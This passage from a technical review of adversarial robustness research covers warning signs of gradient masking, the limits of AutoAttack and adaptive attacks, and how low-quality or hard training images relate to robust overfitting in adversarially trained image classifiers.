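On the first three networks, targeted DLR alone came within 0.3 points of the whole ensemble, so the other attacks added little. The networks' published robust accuracy was still 3.0 to 4.6 points higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, although none of them shows the usual signs of masked gradients. A gap of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack therefore isn't evidence of gradient masking, because a short, untargeted search will miss some adversarial examples on almost any network.

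### Warning signs of gradient masking

Several cheap checks can reveal that an attack has failed on a network:

- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and has the gradients as well. If ignoring the gradients works better, they are misleading. In the table, Square Attack beats Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on feature scattering, the bilateral network and k-winners-take-all.
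- **Rescaling the logits changes the result.** The decisions are the same, so true robustness is the same, and only the attack can have changed.
- **A stronger attack causes a large drop.** *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this sign together with the black-box comparison, and finds evidence of masking in two published defences. One is feature scattering. The other, adversarial interpolation, fell from 68.7% to 36.5% in Croce and Hein's evaluation.
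- **An attack without a limit doesn't succeed everywhere.** With ε above half the colour range, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no network can really be robust there. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) includes a check of this kind using a 100-step PGD attack. The accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 fell from 36.7% at ε = 10/255 to zero at 100/255, as it should.
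- **A huge step size works best.** Auto-PGD lost clearly to ordinary PGD mainly on networks where a fixed step of 2ε was the strongest choice. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a step is really a random search with some guidance, which would explain why it copes better with bad gradients.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that networks trained with PGD or TRADES did better against black-box attacks than against white-box ones, as expected. A network trained with RS-FGSM, a single-step method with a random start, did worse against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. But *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that in some TRADES training runs, the black-box Square Attack was more effective than PGD.

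These checks can expose a failed attack, but passing them is only weak evidence of robustness. Sensible adversarial learning passes the black-box comparison in the table because its accuracy is higher under Square Attack (61.3%) than under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (56.6%), yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 34.2%. The black-box attack was too weak to reveal the problem.

### Why more iterations are not enough

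The obvious way to check a PGD result is to run the attack for longer. If accuracy falls further, the first attack was too short. If it doesn't, there are at least three possible explanations, all with the same accuracy figure: the network may really be robust on the remaining images, the attack may be oscillating around a peak it cannot reach, or the gradient may have vanished.

PGD can overstate robustness even when it runs for many more steps than PGD-10. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with a variant of the single-step FGSM attack. The model had 51.3% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a gap of nearly nine points.

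Plotting the loss during the attack doesn't establish whether PGD has overstated robustness either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked much the same for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. This was a small, single-author study, but it fits the argument that a flattened loss curve shows that the attack has stopped making progress, not why.

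*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) raises a more basic objection to maximizing any substitute loss, arguing that the usual losses are misaligned with classification error. It offers an alternative called BETA, which a later section discusses.

### The limits of AutoAttack

AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes a loose one. The k-winners-take-all network had 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but Croce and Hein then reduced this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images by doubling Square Attack's query limit and giving it ten restarts. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

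Defences with random components need a modified version of AutoAttack, so Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 passes and left out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. In seven of the nine evaluations, robust accuracy was still more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

How people run the test also matters. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omitted FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, and its accuracies were about half a point too high. Faulty software can cause much larger errors. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result of all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences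 to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that reports only "Auto-PGD" therefore gives readers too little information about how the test was run.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

The strongest objection to any fixed test is that a defence can fail in a way its designers never anticipated. An adaptive attack is written or changed for a particular defence by someone who has studied how it works. If a defence cleans up the image before classifying it, for example, the attack has to account for the cleaning step. *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises a dispute over defences that do this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Faulty gradients through the cleaning step, and tests that cleaned each image only once, had inflated the robustness figures.

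Adaptive attacks have a strong record against published defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Attacks succeeded so often that breaking one defence no longer counted as a research contribution, and papers broke eight to thirteen at a time.

Writing an attack for each defence takes expert labour, which is hard to standardise. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. They gave the models each defence's description and code and asked for a program that breaks it. One agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of 24 simplified exercises but on only 13% of 51 real implementations. The best result on the real implementations was 21%. These figures are from early 2025, and current models would very likely do better.

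Adaptive attacks probably matter less for plain adversarial training than for more elaborate defences. PGD training and TRADES produce an ordinary network, with no cleaning step or random component for an attack to work around. Carlini and colleagues included only a few variants of adversarial training in their collection for a similar reason. The variants differ in how they train, and an attack that works on one is likely to work on the others. But feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training also produce ordinary networks, and PGD failed badly on both, so the training method alone doesn't guarantee useful gradients.

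### Evaluation methods since AutoAttack

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automate the choice of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. They start with an empty ensemble and repeatedly add the attack that fools the network on the most additional images per iteration. They built their ensembles on two CIFAR-10 networks, one for each norm, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences. These ensembles matched or beat existing ones on all but one defence, and on 29 they gave a lower robust accuracy than any previous evaluation.

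Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, question the practice of testing at a single ε. Their attacks search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image. Robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images that need a change larger than ε, so one evaluation gives the whole curve. Users can also choose 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. More passes can only lower the curve, so a shorter run is enough to reject a defence if its curve already lies below that of a rival tested with 12,000 passes.

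The choice of ε affects rankings. When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank defences at a range of ε values, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ limit, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five under ℓ2.

At the standard radii, AutoAttack held up well against the new ensembles. Under ℓ2, the ensembles were stronger by 1.5 points on average over 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues hadn't used to build them. Under ℓ∞, the limit in most work on robust overfitting, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points, and the two estimates differed by less than one point on every one of the study's 30 networks. Because the two attacks are built on partly different principles, their close agreement under ℓ∞ suggests that gradient-based attacks have little left to find on these networks.

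The new ensembles don't rule out masked gradients because all their attacks rely on gradients, a limitation that Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the best-supported practice in 2026 is therefore to run the complete AutoAttack, including Square Attack, from a checked implementation and to report results at more than one ε. A defence that adds randomness, abrupt jumps or a cleaning step also needs an adaptive attack.

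## What makes a training example low-quality?

Some training images are much harder than others for an adversarially trained network to learn. Dong and colleagues measure this by attacking every training image in every epoch and counting how often the network still gives the right label. The result is the image's learning stability:

s(x) = (number of epochs in which the network classifies x + δ correctly) / (total number of epochs)

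Here δ is the perturbation that the attack finds in that epoch, so it changes as the network changes. If the network classifies an image correctly under attack in 40 of 160 epochs, the image has a learning stability of 40/160 = 0.25. An example is low-quality if its learning stability is low relative to the rest of the training set.

### Ranks instead of raw values

An image's raw learning stability depends heavily on how long training lasts. Suppose a network first gets an image right in epoch 121 and keeps getting it right. After 160 epochs, it has been right in 40 of them, so the image's learning stability is 0.25. If training continues to epoch 320, it has been right in 200 of 320 epochs, and the value is 0.63. Given enough epochs, the network fits every training image, so all the values rise. The order of the images changes much less, so Dong and colleagues use ranks.

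They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times with PGD-10, ranked the images in each run and averaged each image's ten ranks. A single run of 160 epochs can produce only 161 different values, so thousands of images tie. The average over ten runs has about 1,600 distinct values, which is enough to sort the 50,000 images into ten groups with little overlap, but too few to give each image its own rank.

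An image's difficulty is clearly consistent across training runs. The ranking held when Dong and colleagues changed the random starting weights, the number of epochs, the network or the training method (PGD training, TRADES or MART, a variant of TRADES that puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong). *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a Kendall's rank coefficient of 0.78 between a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18 for a related measure, the loss of each training image under attack. If there were no ties, about 89% of image pairs came in the same order for both networks.

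Dong and colleagues also compared learning stability with three other measures. The network tended to assign a low probability to the correct label of low-quality images, even without an attack. These images also tended to lie close to the decision boundary, as measured by the smallest perturbation that changed the network's prediction. The network tended to learn them late, as measured by the first epoch in which it classified them correctly under attack. Dong and colleagues preferred learning stability because it was more consistent across training settings than these measures.

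Hard images lie closer to the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks widen the difference between easy and hard images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) show this for a linear classifier with two classes. An image at distance d on the correct side of the boundary has an influence of roughly 1/(1 + eᵈ) on the weights, and an attack moves the image closer by ε. For example, if ε = 1, the attack raises the influence of an easy image at d = 4 from 0.02 to 0.05, and that of a hard image at d = 1 from 0.27 to 0.50. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where increasing the training radius markedly raised the prediction error on the 10,000 hardest images but changed it little on the 10,000 easiest.

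### Ambiguous, hard and mislabelled images

The images with the lowest learning stability look ambiguous, and some don't fit their labels well. When Dong and colleagues attacked them at ε = 16/255, twice the usual radius, the altered images took on visible features of the class the network predicted. The most stable images still clearly showed the right class after the attack. Ge, Li and colleagues add in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* that the easy images within a class look much alike, while the hard ones vary.

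"Ambiguous", "hard" and "mislabelled" mean different things, though. An image is ambiguous if people can't tell which class it shows. It is hard if the network rarely classifies it correctly under attack, which is all that learning stability measures. It is mislabelled if its label is wrong. A sharp photograph of a cat with the label "dog" is mislabelled but not ambiguous. A clear picture of an airplane from an unusual angle may be hard, even though its label is right and people can easily tell what it shows.

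Dong and colleagues inspected samples by eye and concluded that low-quality data is not simply label noise. They also note that label errors make up only a small fraction of benchmark datasets. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* emphasizes labels more, arguing that the hardest images are difficult to recognize and may be mislabeled.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that most of the labels on the hardest images are right. They gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD. Standard accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3%. The drop would probably have been much smaller if most of the original labels had already been wrong. Robust accuracy hardly changed, going from 46.1% to 45.7% under Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a strong test with a similar purpose to AutoAttack. The correct labels seem to help the network classify unaltered images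 but to do almost nothing for its robustness.

### The removal experiment

Low learning stability shows that an image is hard to learn, but not whether it is useless or harmful. To test this, Dong and colleagues removed increasingly large fractions of the training set and each time trained a new network from scratch on the rest. In one series they removed the lowest-quality images first. In the other they removed the same number at random, so any difference between the two series comes from which images are missing, not how many. They kept the best checkpoint of each run and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

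Removing training images at random lowered robust accuracy quickly. With PGD training, however, removing the lowest-quality images first lowered it by less than one percentage point for removals of up to 40% of CIFAR-10 (20,000 of its 50,000 training images), 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet. Removing a smaller fraction sometimes raised robust accuracy above that of the full training set. This happened with both PGD training and TRADES on CIFAR-10, and with TRADES on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

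Where Dong and colleagues give exact figures, the gains are small. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after they removed the lowest-quality 20% of the training examples. The training radius varies, but the test radius is always 8/255.

| Training method | Training ε | Standard accuracy, full set → 20% removed (%) | Robust accuracy, full set → 20% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
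| PGD | 8/255 | 83.92 → 82.26 | 48.12 → 48.24 |
| PGD | 12/255 | 76.08 → 77.85 | 48.95 → 49.22 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 81.73 → 78.16 | 48.18 → 49.35 |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 76.56 → 73.53 | 45.40 → 46.85 |

The PGD gain of 0.12 points at 8/255 is negligible, since it amounts to 12 of the 10,000 test images. TRADES gained 1.17 points at the same radius but lost 3.57 points of standard accuracy. Its gain may be only 0.77 points, because another table in the paper gives 48.58% instead of 48.18% for what appears to be the same TRADES baseline. Raising β also increases robustness and lowers standard accuracy, so to show that removing images is worth the lost accuracy, one would have to compare it with a TRADES network trained on all the images, with β set to give the same standard accuracy.

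The TRADES result is also slightly at odds with Dong and colleagues' explanation. They suggest that TRADES, which pushes the model less strongly to fit unlikely labels, already works much as if the low-quality images were missing. If so, we would expect removing them to help TRADES less than PGD training, but it helped TRADES more.

At least at the best checkpoint, the evidence that many images are dispensable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Removing low-quality images makes a larger difference at the last checkpoint because it also reduces robust overfitting, as the next section discusses.

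### Larger networks and smaller radii

The benefit of removing low-quality examples depends on the network. Dong and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of increasing depth with PGD at ε = 12/255, and the gain from removing the lowest-quality 20% shrank as the networks grew. In a WRN-34-10, removal lowered robust accuracy. A larger network can apparently learn something useful from images that only hurt a smaller one. The ranking of images by difficulty could still be the same for both networks, even if the larger one can use more of the hardest images.

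Lee and colleagues did find a benefit from removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 in a fairly large network, a WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy under the A³ attack rose from 51.8% to 52.6% with PGD training and from 54.1% to 54.6% with TRADES, while standard accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.6 points respectively. Under a PGD attack, both networks looked slightly less robust after the removal. But these networks had trained on all the images for 90 of 110 epochs, and the hard ones were removed just before the first cut in the learning rate. The networks may have got most of the benefit of the hard images without having time to memorize them. The radius and the attack were different too, so the result doesn't contradict the reversal in WRN-34-10.

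Both groups found that removing hard examples helps less at small perturbation radii. In Lee and colleagues' tests at ε = 2/255, removing the hardest 10% slightly lowered robust accuracy with both PGD training and TRADES. An image too close to the decision boundary to be classified correctly after a change of eight colour levels may well be classified correctly after a change of two.

### The cost to standard accuracy

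Low-quality images are useful for ordinary training, even though adversarial training can do without them. Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into a high-quality and a low-quality half, each with the same number of images per class. Ordinary training on the low-quality half gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training on the high-quality half.

They also compared the standard accuracy of ordinary and adversarial training on the same data. Adversarial training usually gives lower accuracy. The gap shrank when they removed low-quality images first, but stayed the same or grew when they removed images at random. On the highest-quality 10% of each dataset, the two kinds of training had comparable standard accuracy, and PGD training was more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

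The gap can close because adversarial training improves or because ordinary training gets worse. Ordinary training surely gets worse when only 5,000 images are left and the ones it learns most from are gone. In the table above, adversarial training also usually lost standard accuracy when the low-quality images were removed, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that clean data gives robustness without a loss of standard accuracy.

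Dong and colleagues propose a mechanism for the gap. An attack on an ambiguous image can give it real features of another class, such as airplane, while training keeps the original label. The network then becomes worse at recognizing airplanes. They tested this by further training an ordinarily trained network on attacks aimed mainly at one class. Standard accuracy on that class fell significantly, while other classes were much less affected. When they used only high-quality images, the difference was not significant.

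### Is the definition circular?

Dong and colleagues use learning stability to explain why adversarial training goes wrong, but they derive it from adversarial training itself. The explanation therefore risks being circular, since low stability may only identify the images that adversarial training has trouble with.

Some of the evidence that hard images are low-quality is nearly circular. Lee and colleagues trained a network without the 5,000 hardest images and found that it classified none of them correctly under attack, whereas a network trained on them could classify them all correctly. They take this as a sign that networks can only memorize such images. But they had selected the images because networks kept getting them wrong, so a very low score was likely. Their theorem that hard images reduce robust accuracy also assumes that these images contain no features that survive an attack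 on new data, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

The removal experiment avoids this circularity because it measures accuracy on test images that played no part in the ranking. Its outcome wasn't guaranteed, since hard images are often the most valuable ones in ordinary training. So learning stability does predict which images a small network can be trained without.

"Low-quality" is best understood as "of little use for adversarial training, with this network and this radius", since the images themselves are not necessarily flawed. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images of CIFAR-10. Ordinary training reached similar standard accuracy with either set, 77.6% with the hard images and 78.5% with the easy ones. PGD training at ε = 8/255 reached 39.6% robust accuracy with the easy images but only 8.7% with the hard ones, which is worse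 than guessing among ten classes. At ε = 2/255, training on the hard images gave 22.5%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the images they call low-quality are of high quality for standard training, and they present removing them as a way to study the problem, not as a method to adopt.

### Pruning and reweighting

Other researchers have removed training data mainly to save time. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) selects images by their loss and reports that the choice can favour robust accuracy. In *Less is More* (2023), Li, Zhao and colleagues made adversarial training up to 3.44 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 2.02 times faster on CIFAR-100, with similar or better robust accuracy.

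Lee and colleagues keep the hard images but soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the easiest image keeps a label of 100% for its class, the hardest gets 50%, and the remainder is spread over the other classes. This raised the robust accuracy of their WRN-28-10 from 51.8% to 54.0% under A³ and left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.1%. Removing the hardest 10% of images gave only 52.6%, and softening all labels equally, by about the same average amount, gave 52.0%. Hard images apparently contain information that helps robustness, provided the network isn't trained to predict their labels with full confidence.

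Ge and colleagues call the hardest 30% of images "accuracy-crucial" and the easiest 30% "robustness-crucial", and vary the TRADES penalty β separately for each group. Lowering β on the hard images raised standard accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it on the easy images. Raising β worked better on the easy images. They also found that some earlier methods, such as MART, strengthen robust learning on hard images, while others weaken it.

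The case for removing hard images is weakest when data is plentiful. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images. They removed the 12% of images that a reference network had misclassified in every epoch. Early in training, removing hard images gave better robustness than removing images at random, but the advantage disappeared as the network saw more data. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 58.4% with the hard images removed and 58.6% without removal, while standard accuracy was 86.1% and 87.9%, respectively.

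Maroto and Frossard's own method does nearly the reverse. It estimates how far each image lies from the decision boundary of an already robust network, removes the furthest images, and attacks the nearest ones less strongly. An image 3/255 from the boundary gets a perturbation of at most 3/255 instead of 8/255. Standard accuracy rose to 91.4% and robust accuracy stayed at 58.5%. Most of the gain came from the weaker attacks, not the removal. They measured robustness with a single attack based on the CW loss, so AutoAttack might give lower figures. The method did less well on a harder dataset with 100 classes and larger images, where it raised standard accuracy from 38.3% to 43.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 14.6% to 13.1%. Removing just 10% of the images in that dataset cut robust accuracy to 7.2%.

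## Do low-quality examples cause robust overfitting?

Leaving out enough low-quality images makes robust overfitting disappear on CIFAR-10, at least for a ResNet-18. Dong and colleagues concluded that these images cause it, and a second group reached a similar conclusion. A third group attributes it to images with a small loss, which seems like the opposite explanation because hard images usually have a large loss.

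### Removing images by quality and at random

Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD separately on the high-quality and low-quality halves of CIFAR-10 described earlier. On the high-quality half, robust test accuracy was high and hardly fell after its peak. The network trained on the low-quality half was much less robust and clearly overfitted. Both halves contained equal numbers of each class, so the difference can't come from one class, such as cats, being more common among the low-quality images.

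The removal experiment from the previous section shows the same effect. The overfitting gap shrank as Dong and colleagues removed more of the lowest-quality images. On CIFAR-10, the gap vanished when they removed about 30% of the training set for PGD training and about 50% for TRADES. When they removed images at random, the gap mostly stayed large regardless of how many they removed.

The random series controls for the number of weight updates as well as the number of images. Removing 30% of the images cuts the updates per epoch by 30%, which could reduce overfitting by itself, much as early stopping does. The random series has equally few updates, but the gap remains. A smaller training set normally makes overfitting worse, so it is surprising that a network can overfit less on 35,000 images than on 50,000.

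Learning stability is low mainly for images that the network learns late, so the random control does not separate the effect of low quality from the effect of late learning. In these 160-epoch runs, the first learning-rate cut comes at epoch 80, so an image that the network first classifies correctly after the cut has a stability of at most 0.5. Robust overfitting typically starts around that cut too. Without low-stability images, the network therefore loses much of what it would otherwise learn while it overfits, and the gap might vanish whether those images are ambiguous, mislabelled or just unusual. The experiment is good evidence that late-learned images are needed for robust overfitting in this set-up, but weaker evidence that anything is wrong with them.

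Low-quality images are also not sufficient to cause robust overfitting. When Yan and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 on the usual CIFAR-10 images with SAM as the optimizer, it showed practically no decline. It is also a little puzzling that Dong and colleagues had to remove more images to close the gap for TRADES than for PGD training, since TRADES tends to overfit less and they think it already fits low-quality images less closely.

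### How a network might forget a class

Dong and colleagues conjecture that low-quality images cause robust overfitting through the same mechanism they proposed for the loss of standard accuracy. If an attack adds real airplane features to a blurry image of a ship and training still uses the label "ship", the network becomes easier to fool on real airplanes. The effect should be worse late in training, because attacks on an already robust network are more likely to produce such features. That would explain why robustness first rises and then falls.

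Dong and colleagues tested the idea with a variant of the fine-tuning experiment they had used for standard accuracy. They started from the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained network, trained it for another 30 epochs with targeted attacks, and measured robust accuracy. In the Airplane–Truck run, the attack pushed airplane images towards "truck" and all other images towards "airplane". The Automobile–Truck and Ship–Truck runs worked the same way. In each run, robust accuracy ended significantly lower on the targeted class, while robust accuracy on the other classes was comparable across runs. When they fine-tuned on high-quality images only, the differences were insignificant.

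The forgetting mechanism predicts this result, but I think the result is no more than consistent with it. The runs concentrate nearly all attacks on one class for 30 epochs, whereas ordinary adversarial training spreads them over all ten. The drop could also have another cause. In the Airplane–Truck run, the network trains to defend ships against attacks towards "airplane", which is probably a common confusion, but it trains to defend airplanes only against attacks towards "truck". It could lose robustness on airplanes because it no longer trains on the attacks that threaten them most.

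The result on high-quality images counts against that alternative. But Dong and colleagues describe no comparison with an equally small random subset, the control that makes their removal experiment convincing. They also tested only three classes, each paired with trucks, and chose those three because the network was most robust on them. A more direct test would be to check, in an ordinary training run, whether the classes that lose the most robustness are those whose features the attacks most often add to low-quality images.

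### The study of hard adversarial instances

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, approached the question with a different measure. (They are not the group behind the weight-averaging method described earlier.) They record each training image's loss under attack in every epoch, average it, and turn the averages into a ranking:

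d(x) = share of training images with a lower average loss than x + half the share with the same average loss

An image has a difficulty of 0.9 if its average loss is higher than that of 45,000 of the 50,000 training images. The 2024 journal version uses this scale; the preprint used the reverse, with the hardest images near 0.

The measure depends little on the network. An image's rank differed by less than 0.04 on average between a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide ResNet, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. The attack has a larger effect, with a difference of 0.17 between a ranking from PGD training and one based on unaltered images. An image can therefore be hard under attack without being especially hard otherwise.

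Liu and colleagues also tried the average error rate in place of the average loss, and the two measures correlated at about 0.95. The average error rate under attack is one minus learning stability. The two groups therefore probably ranked the images in nearly the same order, and their studies are independent tests of the effect but not of the definition used to rank the images.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images of CIFAR-10, with equal numbers per class. With PGD training at ε = 8/255, robust overfitting occurred as usual on the random set but not on the easiest set. This confirms Dong and colleagues' finding on a smaller training set, again with a random control. The network trained on the hardest set did no better than guessing, as in Lee and colleagues' similar experiment. Liu and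 colleagues ruled out poor optimization by trying other learning rates, another optimizer and 600 epochs of training, none of which raised robust test accuracy significantly above 10%.

Training on selected subsets is artificial, so the study also tracked an ordinary run on the full training set, with the images split into ten groups by difficulty. The loss of the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss of the hard groups fell fastest, and robust test error rose over the same period. The losses fell in the same order in a 600-epoch run. This timing is consistent with the claim that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, but it can't establish it, because the cut in the learning rate changes many things at once.

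Hard images still helped, however. When Liu and colleagues started with the easiest 10,000 images and added harder ones in steps, the best checkpoint kept improving up to the full training set, though the last checkpoint didn't necessarily improve. So the network seems to benefit from hard images before it fits them closely, and early stopping preserves that benefit.

Dong and colleagues had guessed that several existing remedies for robust overfitting work by holding back the learning of low-quality images. Liu and colleagues checked two such remedies:

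- **Instance-adaptive training** gives each image its own perturbation radius, raising it when the network withstands the attack and lowering it when it doesn't. Hard images ended up with smaller radii, and the correlation between easiness and radius was 0.84.
- **Self-adaptive training** gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions and gives less weight to images on which it is unsure. The hardest tenth of the images had a weight of only about 0.4, compared with nearly 1 for the easiest tenth.

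Both methods mostly prevented the late rise in robust test error. Liu and colleagues then built the idea into a fast form of adversarial training, weighting each image by the probability that the network gives to its correct label under attack. A 34-layer Wide ResNet reached 46.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, compared with a published 44.5% for the same method without weights. Blending the labels with the network's past predictions gave 51.2%. Changing the labels helped more than giving hard images less weight, as it did with Lee and colleagues' softened labels.

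### What the theory adds

Liu and colleagues also prove two results about hard examples. The first concerns a linear classifier with two classes. Each example is a random point around +r·η or −r·η, where η is the direction that separates the classes and r is how far apart they are, so a small r means hard examples. The classifier trains on examples with one value of r, with many more dimensions than examples. Its robust error on test examples with separation r′ is then

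P( Z > r′ · g(r) − ε )

where Z is a standard normal variable, ε limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, and g(r) measures how closely the learned direction lines up with η. Training on easier examples gives a larger g.

Suppose g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.6 after training on hard ones, and r′ is 3. Without an attack, the errors are 0.3% and 3.6%. With ε = 1, they rise to 4.5% and 21.2%. Training on hard examples instead of easy ones therefore adds about 3 percentage points of error without an attack and about 17 with one. The theorem's corollary shows that this difference always grows with ε under its assumptions.

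This account explains why hard examples matter more at larger radii, but not how adversarial training causes robust overfitting. In the same model, adversarial training converges to the same classifier direction as ordinary training as long as the examples remain separable under attack, so the growing penalty comes entirely from the attack at test time. The result also describes only the converged classifier, so it can't explain why robustness peaks and then declines.

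The second result covers nonlinear networks and has more to do with timing. It gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that produced it. A large constant means that a small perturbation may have a large effect. For a network with very many weights, the bound is approximately

(γ / 128) · √( nm / (b c log(4WJ/γ)) ),  with γ = σ² + h² − C

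Here n is the number of training examples, m the number of input values and b the number of weights, while c, W and J are constants that depend on the data and the network. The important part is γ, which rises with σ² and h. σ² measures how unpredictable the label is given the input, and h measures how much the output varies within the allowed perturbations and normally grows with ε. γ falls with C, the squared training error under attack, so the bound goes up as the network fits its training data more closely. Intuitively, a network that has to match unpredictable labels exactly must change its output sharply between neighbouring images.

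Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant for ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 images of CIFAR-10 (in units of 10,000):

| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

The estimate for the hardest images is 12 times that for the easiest at ε = 2/255 and 39 times at 8/255, which is the pattern the theory predicts. The estimates also rose during training, much faster on hard images. But the theorem gives a lower bound and the measurements are upper bounds, so the true constants could lie anywhere between them. The lower bound is probably very loose, because it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of weights. "Hard" means that the label is unpredictable, which fits ambiguous images better than clear pictures of unusual objects.

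The dependence on ε at least has solid experimental support. Liu and colleagues tested several radii under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, and robust overfitting on the random and hardest images worsened as the radius grew.

### Memorization

If hard images do harm late in training, it is probably because the network memorizes them, fitting their labels without learning anything that carries over to other images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tested whether networks can do this during adversarial training by giving the training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing individual images. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), PGD training failed to converge, while TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy. A likely reason is that TRADES applies the labels only to unaltered images, where random labels are easier to fit.

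The TRADES result shows that the networks have enough capacity to memorize attacked images, so the failure of PGD training must come from the method. Real hard images are a much milder case because most of their labels are correct. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* goes on to identify memorization as a cause of robust overfitting and proposes a training method to reduce it. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) also links memorization to the behaviour of adversarial training and proposes a method called BAT.

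Memorization may explain why robustness declines late in training but not why networks are vulnerable to attacks in the first place. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* infers that memorization isn't the source of that vulnerability, because earlier work attributes adversarial examples to features that are useful for classification but easy to disturb. The survey found no studies of the question itself.

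*On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023) already makes Lin's argument that memorization underlies ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting, and calls the shared behaviour over-memorization. When a network over-memorizes an attacked image, it also tends to be highly confident about the unaltered version. The paper's proposed remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM), is meant to prevent the network from over-memorizing patterns before overfitting sets in. One version uses data augmentation, so its effectiveness depends on how well the augmentation works.

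A shared symptom is weaker evidence than a shared cause. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* leaves the theory of the underlying mechanisms open, and Lin still listed it as an open question in 2025. But the link with confidence is useful, because high confidence in the correct label means a small loss.

### The case against small-loss images

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) first examined the effect of the perturbation radius by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 10/255. At small radii, they found no robust overfitting, and most training images had a small loss. At large radii, the networks did overfit, and the training set had a mixture of small and large losses.

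The overfitting could come from the images with large losses or from those with small losses, and Yu and colleagues tested both explanations at ε = 8/255. They first left out the large-loss images from around epoch 100, just before overfitting would normally begin, and the network still overfitted clearly. When they instead left out images in a range of small losses from the start of training, the overfitting disappeared.

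Some of the small-loss images already had a small loss before the learning rate was first cut, at epoch 100, while others reached a small loss only afterwards. Yu and colleagues left out each group separately and found that the second was mainly responsible for robust overfitting. Their explanation is that the network has become more robust by then, so the attacks on these images are now too weak for it to learn from, and continuing to train on them does harm.

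Leaving out small-loss images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues keep them and raise their loss instead. Their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), intervenes only when an image's loss under attack is below a threshold, which is 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They tried two interventions. Loss scaling multiplies a small loss up to the threshold, which amounts to using a larger learning rate for that image. Weight perturbation shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss of the small-loss images, and trains on those images with the shifted weights.

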